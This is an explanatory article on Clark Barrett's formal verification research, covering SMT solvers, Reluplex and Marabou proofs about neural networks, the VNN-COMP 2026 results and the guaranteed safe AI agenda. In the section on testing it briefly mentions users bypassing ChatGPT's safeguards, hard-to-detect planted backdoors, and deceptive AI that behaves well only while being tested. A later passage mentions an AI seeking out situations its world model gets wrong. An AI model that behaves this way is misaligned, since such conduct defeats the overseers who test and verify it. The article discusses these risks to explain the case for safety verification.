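# Clark Barrett on formal verification of neural networks and guaranteed safe AI

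## Barrett's field and his view of AI risk

Clark Barrett is a computer scientist at Stanford University. He works on automated reasoning, which uses computer programs to carry out logical proofs, and especially on its main practical use, formal verification. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Engineers use it on computer chips and software. Barrett and his colleagues have extended it to neural networks with the programs Reluplex and Marabou, and now work on proofs for code that AI systems write. He also co-wrote "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", a 2024 position paper with 17 authors on giving AI systems mathematical safety guarantees.

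Barrett earned his doctorate at Stanford in 2003 and worked at New York University until 2016. His Stanford faculty profile, *Clark Barrett*, also mentions early work at 0-in Design Automation, where he helped build one of the first commercially successful tool sets for verifying hardware. Back at Stanford, he has co-directed the Center for AI Safety since 2019 and directed the Center for Automated Reasoning since 2021. The Computer Aided Verification conference, a leading meeting in the field, has given him its award twice, in 2021 for helping develop the solvers that much of formal verification relies on and in 2024 for bringing formal methods to neural networks.

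Barrett has a stake in the formal methods he recommends. He is affiliated with Amazon as well as Stanford, and Amazon pays for research in formal methods and relies on the results. Barrett (2026), in *CSLib*, the slides of a talk about a shared library of machine-checked computer science, listed himself under "Stanford and Amazon". The company's own account, Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, dates the connection to 2018, when Barrett heard an Amazon scientist, Byron Cook, describe how his team used a solver that Barrett had worked on for almost 20 years. Amazon gave Barrett's laboratory small grants, then larger ones, and in 2023 he became an Amazon Scholar. By Amazon's count, the current version of the solver, cvc5, now handles about a billion queries a day for the company, some of them in a service that helps customers control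 who can reach their data.

### Testing, proof and specification

Designs are usually checked by testing them. But a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. Testers therefore try only a sample, which can reveal errors but can't show that the circuit works on the remaining inputs. A proof covers every input at once, just as a proof about triangles applies to all triangles.

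A proof needs an exact statement to prove. In formal verification that statement is the specification: the requirement, written in a precise mathematical language. Barrett (2003), in *Checking Validity of Quantifier-Free Formulas in Combinations of First-Order Theories*, his doctoral thesis, took his motivating example from processor design. An engineer has a simple description of what the processor should do at each step, and a detailed design that is supposed to do it. The two have different internal states, so the engineer also supplies a function, Abs, that turns any state of the detailed design into the matching state of the simple description. The design is correct if, for every state q,

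Spec(Abs(q)) = Abs(Impl(q))

where Impl is one step of the detailed design and Spec is one step of the simple description. Taking a step and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying and then taking a step. Simulation checks this equation for as many states as time allows. Formal verification aims to prove it for all of them.

The guarantee covers only what is in the equation. If the engineer wrote the wrong behaviour into Spec, the proof can succeed and the chip will still be wrong. The equation also leaves out overheating and manufacturing faults. Barbosa, Barrett and colleagues are careful to say in *Generating and Exploiting Automated Reasoning Proof Certificates* that successful verification can guarantee freedom from "certain kinds of design errors".

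### How a solver proves a property

Most of Barrett's work concerns SMT solvers. The initials stand for satisfiability modulo theories, and an SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. It answers SAT if some assignment of values meets all the constraints and UNSAT if none does. To prove a property with such a program, an engineer asks it for a violation. Suppose the claim is that whenever x is less than y, x is also less than y + 0. The query states the premise and denies the conclusion, which gives the pair of constraints with which Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues (2021), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, open their handbook chapter on the subject:

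x < y  
not (x < y + 0)

No two integers satisfy both lines, so the answer is UNSAT and the claim holds for every x and y. If the engineer changes the 0 to −1, the answer becomes SAT, because x = 1 and y = 2 satisfy both lines. These values are a counterexample to the altered claim.

The "theories" in the name fix what the symbols mean. In pure logic, the plus sign could stand for any operation, and both lines could be true under some odd reading. An SMT solver for integer arithmetic treats the plus sign as ordinary addition.

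The most common design combines a SAT solver with a theory solver. The SAT solver handles only combinations of true and false, so it receives a version of the query in which letters replace the arithmetic. If A stands for "x < y" and B for "x < y + 0", the query becomes "A and not B", and the SAT solver picks A true and B false. The theory solver then checks whether the arithmetic permits that choice. Here it does not, so the theory solver returns a new constraint that rules the combination out. The SAT solver has no other combination to try, and the answer is UNSAT. On a realistic query this exchange can repeat thousands of times, but each new constraint may eliminate an enormous number of cases at once, which makes the method fast. In his thesis Barrett coupled his group's tool, CVC, to an existing SAT solver and tested the pair on 12 processor problems. The pair was faster on 11 of them,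 and it took 1.14 seconds to solve one that CVC alone had not finished in 10,000 seconds.

Barrett was one of several founders of the field now known as SMT. Stanford's profile credits his thesis with introducing the technique, but Barrett and colleagues trace the field's roots to the late 1970s and say that several groups independently began work on modern solvers in the late 1990s. The thesis itself describes two similar efforts then under way at Compaq and at the research institute SRI.

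Solvers do not always reach an answer. No program can settle every statement of first-order logic, the general language in which such claims are written, so Barrett limited his tool to formulas without "for all" or "there exists". Even then, a hard query can run longer than anyone is willing to wait. If a query times out, the property may be either true or false.

### Soundness

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. Anyone can check a solver's SAT answer by putting the values into the constraints. UNSAT is the claim that no such values exist, and it requires more trust because a bug that makes the solver skip part of the search can produce the same answer as a real proof.

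Barrett met the problem early. The predecessor of CVC had outgrown its theory, and he admitted in his thesis that this had lowered his group's confidence in the tool. He responded by proving the core of the new algorithm correct by hand, in an appendix of about 130 pages. The work took years, and he asked himself afterwards whether a verified algorithm was worth it. He concluded, with some qualification, that it was, because the effort had forced on him an understanding that he thought nobody could get any other way. The proof shows that any answer the algorithm gives is correct, but not that the algorithm always finishes. It also applies only to the algorithm as described in the thesis. Aaron Stump, a colleague, wrote most of the code that people ran, and the proof doesn't cover it.

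Few teams could repeat such a proof each time they changed their program. The newer approach is to make the solver write out its reasoning for each answer as a certificate that a separate, much simpler program can check, so the user has to trust only the checker. Barrett (2023), in *Proof Certificates in Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, put the question of whether one can trust SMT solvers at the top of his agenda. In a talk the same year, *Better SMT proofs for certifying compliance and correctness*, his collaborator Haniel Barbosa explained that trusting a solver means assuming that its large and complex code contains no bug that leads to a wrong result.

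### Neural networks as constraints

Like a processor design, a trained neural network consists of operations that an engineer can write down as constraints. Each node multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight and adds up the results together with a constant. In many networks, the node then applies a function called ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The outputs of one layer of nodes are the inputs of the next. Training adjusts the weights, which are fixed numbers once it stops.

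To verify a property, the engineer gives the solver three groups of constraints: the range of inputs to check, the network's arithmetic, and an output the specification forbids. If the solver returns UNSAT, no input in the range leads to the forbidden output. In the abstract of his 2018 talk *Towards Formally Verified Deep Neural Networks*, Barrett describes the aim as ensuring that properties hold for any input the network might meet in use.

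The ReLUs make verification difficult. Weighted sums are linear, and solvers handle large systems of linear constraints well. But each ReLU has two cases, depending on whether the sum is negative, so a network with n of them has up to 2^n combinations. With 300 ReLUs, that is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), a survey Barrett co-wrote, also notes that the operations are simple arithmetic but that verifying their combined effect can be very hard. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to avoid working through all those cases with a method of the same name, which they tested on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

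### What Barrett thinks the risks are

Barrett discusses AI risk at some length in an interview with Vikas Shah, Thought Economics' *AI Safety*, which also includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The interview is also listed as Thought Economics' *Making AI Safe*, dated 12 December 2025, so Barrett had given his answers by then.

Asked about the risks of today's systems, Barrett said people should worry most about bad human actors, and he mentioned misinformation, fraud and the use of AI to get past security systems. His own methods address only part of that list. A proof can rule out a software flaw that an attacker would otherwise exploit, but it is much harder to see what specification would rule out persuasive lies.

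Barrett described the whole subject of catastrophe from superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) as speculative. He told Shah that he is "not a big doomsayer" and does not think such a catastrophe is highly likely. He gave no probability, and "not highly likely" is compatible with a wide range of them. He does think the outcome is highly uncertain, and concluded that people should be cautious and prepare. He would like researchers to explore AI that is safe by design.

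Barrett was just as unwilling to say when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. In 2025 or earlier, he said it could be a year or a hundred years away, and that nobody really knows. In the May 2026 slides, he described AI capabilities as advancing "at a furious pace", citing reasoning about code and writing formal proofs, but he gave no new estimate for AGI. By AGI he meant a system that can change and act on its own. He considered the language models of the time essentially passive, because their weights were fixed and they turned an input into an output without real memory or reflection.

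That definition creates a problem for verification, because a proof about a network applies only to one set of weights. If the weights change, someone has to prove the property again. Yampolskiy argues in Thought Economics that proofs work reasonably well for static software, but that nobody has tools that could certify a system that keeps learning and improving itself. He adds that every verifier can make mistakes and so needs its own verifier, without end. Certificates and small checkers shorten that regress a good deal but do not eliminate it.

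When Shah suggested that the real danger might be cultural collapse, Barrett said that this concerned him more than superintelligence. He worries about people coming to depend on flawed AI agents, and about a flood of second-rate generated content on top of the disinformation that society was already failing to contain. He complained that he could not persuade companies that putting a language model on their website without human oversight was a bad idea. He sees a role for government but doubts that the political will exists, and he repeated a hope he hears among colleagues for a "Goldilocks" bad experience, presumably one serious enough to change minds without being a disaster. He still describes himself as an optimist. He expects people to learn, perhaps roughly, what they can and cannot rely on AI to do, and he finds the technology a tremendous help to users who know their subject well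 enough to notice its mistakes.

Barrett wrote a shorter statement for *Clark Barrett*, his profile on the site of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He said that existential risk is one of the aspects of AI safety that the Stanford center cares about. He named research on techniques for understanding, decomposing and explaining complex AI systems as crucial for reducing that risk, and did not mention proof.

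With 22 coauthors, Barrett also wrote *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (Barrett, Boyd and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop held at Google on 27 June 2023. It lists misuses such as tailored phishing, deepfakes and automatically written malware. In his 2026 slides, Barrett recalled that the workshop's participants were worried that generative AI would find security holes and leave everyone's systems less safe. He told them that formal verification was a solution, and nobody answered. The slides then give the traditional objections: verification demands a monumental effort from experts, the automated techniques are too weak or do not scale, and the economics do not work. In March 2025 he attended a summit on guaranteed safe AI in San Francisco, where almost every talk mentioned formal methods, and this time he was the one who was silent.

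## Proving properties of a neural network with Reluplex and Marabou

### Why ReLUs make the problem hard

A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. Once a solver fixes the state of every ReLU, the network becomes a set of linear equations. The simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints, can usually settle such a query quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations of states, and Katz and colleagues found that solvers that try them one by one can handle only very small networks.

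They also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete. Problems in the class NP have solutions that anyone can check quickly. Here the check consists of running a proposed input through the network and looking at the output. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in the class. The proof translates a well-known hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The puzzle consists of clauses with three alternatives each, and the task is to choose true and false values so that every clause has at least one true alternative. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can compute whether a clause holds:

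y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

If all three alternatives are 0, then y is 0. If at least one of them is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. A last node adds up the results for all the clauses, and the verifier has to determine whether the total can equal the number of clauses. Extra ReLUs keep each input close to 0 or 1, since an input could otherwise be 0.4. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known method can do. This is a worst-case result, though, and SAT solvers have the same limitation but still solve many large practical problems.

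### How Reluplex searches

The non-linear elements of a network are the hard part for Reluplex, whose name joins "ReLU" and "simplex". In his 2018 talk, Barrett described the idea as leaving them aside for as long as possible and considering them only if needed.

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. Every variable has a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound. All the values start at zero, which usually violates some bound. Reluplex fixes these violations first, using the two operations of the simplex method. An update changes one variable and recalculates those that depend on it. If the variable that has to change is calculated from others, a pivot first rewrites the equations so that one of those others is calculated from it instead.

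When all the values are within their bounds, Reluplex looks for a ReLU whose output does not match its input and changes one of the two to fit. This may push another variable out of bounds, in which case Reluplex goes back to repairing bounds. If every bound and every ReLU eventually holds, the answer is SAT and the current values are the solution.

Some ReLU constraints are repeatedly violated again after the program repairs them. In the experiments, once the program had repaired the same ReLU five times, it split the query into two cases, one with the ReLU active and the other with it inactive. It has to rule out both cases to answer UNSAT.

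Reluplex also tightens the bounds as it goes. If the sum entering a ReLU must lie between 2 and 3, that ReLU is active and needs no split. If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the case has no solution and the program can abandon it. Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds settled the rest.

### Two queries on a small network

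The paper illustrates the method on a network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y. Let s and t be the sums entering the ReLUs, and a and b the values coming out:

s = x, t = −x  
a = max(0, s), b = max(0, t)  
y = a + b

By these equations, the network computes |x|, so its output equals its input only when x is at least 0. An input of −1, for example, gives an output of 1. Katz and colleagues describe the output as always identical to the input, but the error doesn't affect their example, where x lies between 0 and 1.

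The query asks whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex proceeds as follows:

1. All the values start at 0. The output y is too low, so an update raises it to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals a + b. A pivot and an update raise a to 0.5.
3. The first ReLU is broken, because a is 0.5 while s is still 0. Reluplex raises s to 0.5.
4. Since s must equal x, another pivot and update raise x to 0.5. The same operations then lower t to −0.5.
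5. The second ReLU should output max(0, −0.5), which is 0, and b is already 0.

Everything holds, so the answer is SAT with x = 0.5, and the program never had to split.

Now suppose the query is whether any input in the same range gives an output of at least 1.5. Since s equals x, it lies between 0 and 1, and so does a. Since t equals −x, it is never positive, so b must be 0. The output y = a + b is therefore at most 1 for all of the infinitely many inputs between 0 and 1. The query sets a lower bound of 1.5 on y, which exceeds this upper bound, so the answer is UNSAT.

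Bounds alone are not always enough. If x ranges from −1 to 1, then a and b can each be as high as 1, so adding their bounds allows an output of 2. The output never exceeds 1, because a and b are never both positive, but the separate bounds don't capture that. The solver can establish the tighter limit by splitting on the first ReLU. If that ReLU is active, x is at least 0 and b is 0. If it is inactive, x is at most 0 and a is 0. The output is at most 1 in both cases. In a deep network, this slack in the bounds builds up from layer to layer, and the solver needs more splits to remove it.

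### The aircraft study

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had relied on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs. Its five inputs are the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the two speeds. It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right) and recommends the one with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't exclude a bad advisory somewhere between the simulated points.

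The first experiment compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three. Yices and MathSat solved two each. Z3 solved none, and neither did CVC4, which comes from Barrett's own line of solvers. All eight queries had solutions, so the results show that Reluplex was better at finding solutions, but are weaker evidence of how it compares at proving that none exist.

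The main experiment covered ten properties. Each query asked for a violation, so UNSAT means that the property holds.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Intruder far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold | UNSAT on 41 networks, timeout on 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | UNSAT on 1 network, SAT on 35 |
| 3 and 4. Intruder close and directly ahead: the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | UNSAT on all 42 networks tried |
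| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The expected advisory appears throughout a particular region | UNSAT on the one network tried for each |
| 7. Large vertical separation: the advisory is never a strong turn | Timeout on the one network tried |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a "weak left": the advisory is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | SAT on the one network tried |

The 41 proofs of property 1 took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total. That is slow, but Reluplex skipped almost all of the 2^300 possible combinations. Reluplex took 11 hours to find the counterexample to property 8, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. This confirmed a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

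Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, and this time nobody proposed to fix the networks. The solver had correctly found violations of a property that was wrongly specified.

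The proofs that succeeded are also narrower than their descriptions suggest. "Directly ahead" in property 3 means within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead and between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with both aircraft flying at more than 950 feet per second, so the proof doesn't cover an intruder at 1,400 feet. All these properties concern which advisory the network outputs. An aircraft that follows the advisories may or may not avoid a collision, depending on how both aircraft move afterwards. Katz and colleagues left that question for future work, which would need some model of the aircraft's surroundings.

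Rounding error is a further weakness. The paper includes a proof that the Reluplex method is sound, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower, so the program used floating-point numbers, which computers round after each operation. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and recomputed its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this raises confidence in the answers but does not guarantee soundness. The properties reported as proved in 2017 therefore depend on the assumption that no rounding error changed an answer.

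### Local and global robustness

A very small change to the input sometimes changes a neural network's answer. A network is locally robust at an input x, up to δ, if it gives the same answer for every input x′ whose numbers each differ from the corresponding numbers in x by at most δ. To check this, the solver looks for an x′ within that distance that gets a different answer.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on five inputs to one of the aircraft networks, using five values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1 for each. At three of the inputs, Reluplex proved robustness for all five values. At the other two, it proved robustness up to 0.025 and found a counterexample at 0.05. Larger regions took far longer to verify. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at 0.01 and four hours at 0.1. Each result covers only the region around one input, so even many results leave most of the input space unexamined.

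Global robustness covers all inputs. The solver receives two copies of the network and looks for two inputs within δ of each other whose output scores differ by more than a set amount ε. The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, and the search is no longer limited to a small region. In 2017 Reluplex could verify global robustness only for small networks, and the problem is still a research topic. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) approaches it by representing sets of inputs as simple geometric shapes and sending those through a network.

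### Marabou and proofs that others can check

Marabou began in 2019 as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), which lists Barrett last of its 17 authors, describes the second version. The first version handled only ReLUs and maximums, while the second supports more than ten kinds of non-linear function and no longer uses the Reluplex procedure by default. The replacement, DeepSoI, adds up how badly the current values violate all the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero, instead of repairing one ReLU at a time. If it can't lower the total, it splits on the ReLU that affects the total most. Before each round, Marabou tightens the bounds layer by layer throughout the network.

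Researchers applied Marabou to Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on shared computers. The specification was that users can't get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved this for the vast majority of the job profiles examined and found violations in some.

Marabou can also produce certificates for its UNSAT answers, using a method that Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz published in 2022. It relies on a version of Farkas' lemma, which says that if no values satisfy a set of linear constraints, some combination of the constraints is an obvious contradiction. In the small network above, the first ReLU passes x on and the second outputs 0, so the equations combine into y − x = 0. But y is at least 1.5 and x is at most 1, so y − x is at least 0.5. Anyone can check this contradiction without repeating the search. For a query with splits, the certificate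 is a tree with a branch for each case and a contradiction at the end of each branch. It also has to justify any bounds that the solver derived from the ReLUs.

The checker is much simpler than the solver, which partly addresses the concern about bugs and rounding. In 2024, Wu and colleagues were still developing a checker that was precise and itself formally verified, and certificates did not yet work with some of Marabou's features, including its parallel mode.

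### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2026 results. Marabou was not among the 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds for whole layers on graphics processors and splits only where the bounds are too loose.

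The aircraft networks are now easy to verify. Three tools settled all 186 queries on them within a limit of 116 seconds per query, including the property 7 query on which Reluplex had timed out. These networks have about 13,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), while the largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million. *What Can we Prove About Neural Networks?* (2021), a set of seminar slides from Stony Brook University, estimated that one method would need 1.9 terabytes just to store the possible values of VGG-16's first layer when every pixel could vary. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the competition's VGG-16 queries, some of which let a single pixel vary while others let every pixel vary.

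However, a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The competition also included two vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on the same design as language models. Their designers had shrunk and simplified them to make verification possible, and they have at most 76,000 parameters. The queries allowed each colour value in an image to change by one step out of 255. The benchmark's designers had removed the queries that were easy to prove and most of those with counterexamples, which left 200. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition, and this benchmark had so few counterexamples that it was unlikely to reveal a false proof.

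Making a network provably robust also lowers its accuracy. A separate benchmark in the competition uses convolutional image classifiers trained to be robust. One of them labels 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was correct and would stay the same if each colour value moved by up to two steps out of 255. A network of the same design trained to withstand eight steps labelled 57% of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 35%.

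False answers remain a practical problem. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one wrong or unsupported answer from eight of the 13 tools, including the winner. They recorded none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, a proof counts as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed. The organisers' longer-term goals include making UNSAT proofs compulsory. Even those proofs might not hold for the network in use, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network rounds its results.

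### How far this is from language models

One set of competition queries does involve language. It tests whether a classifier still recognises a sentence, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot, when it is reworded. Two tools settled all 1,080 queries: the property held in 418 and failed in 662. But the proofs cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model turns each sentence into the 30 numbers that the classifier receives, and the proofs don't show that this model represents new wordings correctly.

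Work on the internals of language models has reached GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines the version with 124 million parameters and focuses on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words. For very small changes (a radius of 0.001), its method certified 47.9% of the queries about attention in the second of the model's 12 layers, compared with 0.2% for CROWN, an established method. These results cover one internal step and do not establish what text the model will produce. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as this version of GPT-2.

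*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the leading verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. An incomplete verifier can still be sound, but it may return "unknown" for a property that holds. On a large enough network, it could return "unknown" for nearly every property.

Even with better algorithms, stating what to prove would still be difficult. "Every harmful request" has no simple mathematical description like the one for a small change in pixel values. Listing every possible text is impractical too, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which can only query a model may have to try every sequence in the worst case. Tools like Marabou avoid that limit by reading the model's weights, but they still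 need a compact description of the inputs.

Wu, Marabou's lead developer, makes much the same distinction. In the talk abstract *AI meets AR*, he recommends direct proofs about a network particularly for systems that do not generate content, such as robot controllers. For models that write programs, he proposes checking the programs instead.

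## Guaranteed safe AI and the dispute over what it can guarantee

A proof about a network's outputs does not establish what those outputs do in the world. Barrett wants developers to think about guarantees much earlier. In the Thought Economics interview, he complained that big companies were "just throwing all the data at the models" without knowing what would come out. He said a more cautious developer would ask what guarantees are possible and then build the system so that they hold. He knew professors and large companies working on this, but admitted nobody had yet shown a viable prototype. He thought a prototype might be needed to persuade universities and governments to invest heavily.

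Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the fullest plan for such an alternative in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse led the writing equally, joined by six other core authors and nine contributing authors, including Barrett. The paper's claims are therefore joint, and they go further than Barrett's call for research into safe design. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that guarantees of this kind will become necessary as AI systems grow more dangerous, and that testing can't supply them.

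### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes how well the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right. In symbols, the guarantee has the form

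P_M(the system violates S) ≤ p

where M is the world model, S is the specification and p is the limit that the verifier establishes. A full proof of safety is the case p = 0.

Under the definition, the specification should also express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and if feasible it should err on the side of including too much.

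For the aircraft networks, a world model would describe how both aircraft move, and the specification could then require a minimum distance between them instead of a particular advisory.

In the architecture that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, the AI system doesn't act on the world directly. It proposes an output, and the output takes effect only if the verifier approves it. The AI can therefore remain a black box. The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

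| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges use their intuition | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
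| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that humans have audited | The same search, also using internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
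| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for humans to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a verifier at level 8 or above. A search at level 6 or 7 would eventually reach every input, but in practice someone has to stop it without knowing how much it has missed. At level 8, a formula gives that amount. Their formal definition is looser, since it also accepts "asymptotic" guarantees, which hold only in the limit. Level 10 is more than a formal proof needs, because a program of a few hundred lines can check proofs that no human could read.

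A high grade doesn't make a system safe. The aircraft proofs don't cover collisions, yet they would reach level 9 for the verifier if not for the rounding problem. They arguably also reach level 5 for the world model, because a network's advisory for a given input is the same in every possible world.

### Why the authors distrust testing

Red-teamers try to provoke dangerous behaviour before a release, but they can miss failures. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger.

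The authors accept that testing can produce numerical estimates of risk. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, they conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles under the same conditions. Even this overstates the evidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still pass the test about 37% of the time. Conditions also change. For example, human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. A deceptive AI system is harder to test, because it could recognise the test and behave well only during it.

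The authors cite civil engineering as an example of doing better. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports probability bounds more than full proofs, since the later failure rate is low but not zero.

Safety engineers already derive some bounds by calculation. If a car's camera and laser scanner each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in a million. If fog impairs both at once, their errors are no longer independent and the calculation doesn't hold. Such a bound requires less than a full proof does, but it still depends on assumptions about the world.

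### The self-driving car

For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a specification called a "rulebook", which ranks rules by priority. Avoiding a pedestrian might outrank staying in lane, for example. The world model is a set of scenarios that describe the car's other components, the road users and their possible behaviour, the weather and the time of day. Experts write some of the model and the rest comes from data. The specification can concern the behaviour of the whole car rather than the output of its vision network, so nobody has to define in logic what a pedestrian looks like.

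The main guarantee applies only within those scenarios. During the drive, monitors check whether the assumptions still hold. If the model assumes a dry road and a monitor detects ice, a backup system takes over, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. The backup follows a smaller set of rules and has its own world model, which assumes less about the surroundings. This is sensible engineering, but it works only if the sensors detect the problem in time.

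### When the world model is wrong

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how errors in the world model weaken a proof. Suppose a plan runs for n steps, the verifier has proved that it meets the specification within the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The model is then right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, and whenever it is, the proof applies. So

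P(the plan meets the specification in reality) ≥ (1 − ε)^n

For 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.001 gives about 0.37, and an ε of 0.000001 gives 0.999. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so even with the smaller ε, the proof supports only about 96.5% confidence for that hour. The true figure may be higher, because many errors in a model cause no accident.

The formula also assumes that ε bounds the probability of an error at each step given that all earlier steps were correct. If ε bounds only the overall probability of an error at each step, the probability that every step is correct is guaranteed only to be at least 1 − nε, which is zero for 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.001.

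The calculation extends to a verifier that has only a probability bound. If the plan fails within the model with probability at most p, it fails in reality with probability at most

p + 1 − (1 − ε)^n

With 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.001, model error alone contributes 0.63, so lowering p from 0.001 to zero with a full proof makes little difference. If ε is 0.000001, model error contributes only 0.001, and a better proof is worthwhile.

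The verifier can't supply ε, so someone has to estimate it by comparing the model with the world. This estimate has the same weaknesses as testing. They are most serious when an attacker, or the AI itself, looks for situations that the model gets wrong, because the error rate in ordinary use is then a poor guide.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics of the agenda point out that complex machines in the physical world, such as drones and DNA synthesisers, don't come with proofs that they can't do harm. Barrett concedes much of this in his remark about the missing prototype. Dalrymple and colleagues can point to narrower successes, such as probabilistic guarantees that a robot avoids collisions or that a drone's controller stays within a safe region, but these guarantees, too, are relative to a model. The critics' objection is strong against anyone who promises a full proof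 about physical outcomes, but weaker against probability bounds, which engineers already use, provided that nobody mistakes a bound within a model for a measured failure rate.

A related objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately, even in principle. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. For instance, it can include a range of possible behaviours for a pedestrian, rather than a single prediction, and the verifier must then check the plan against each one. But a range wide enough to be certain of covering what the pedestrian does may be useless, because if the pedestrian might jump in front of the car at any moment, no plan that involves driving is safe.

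They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument seems hasty, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while the verifier has to rule out every serious failure. The attacker's knowledge might also be stored in a neural network that no human can audit.

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI lastly reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it helps regulators, who can then challenge the assumptions. But making the assumptions explicit doesn't show that they are good enough for a guarantee.

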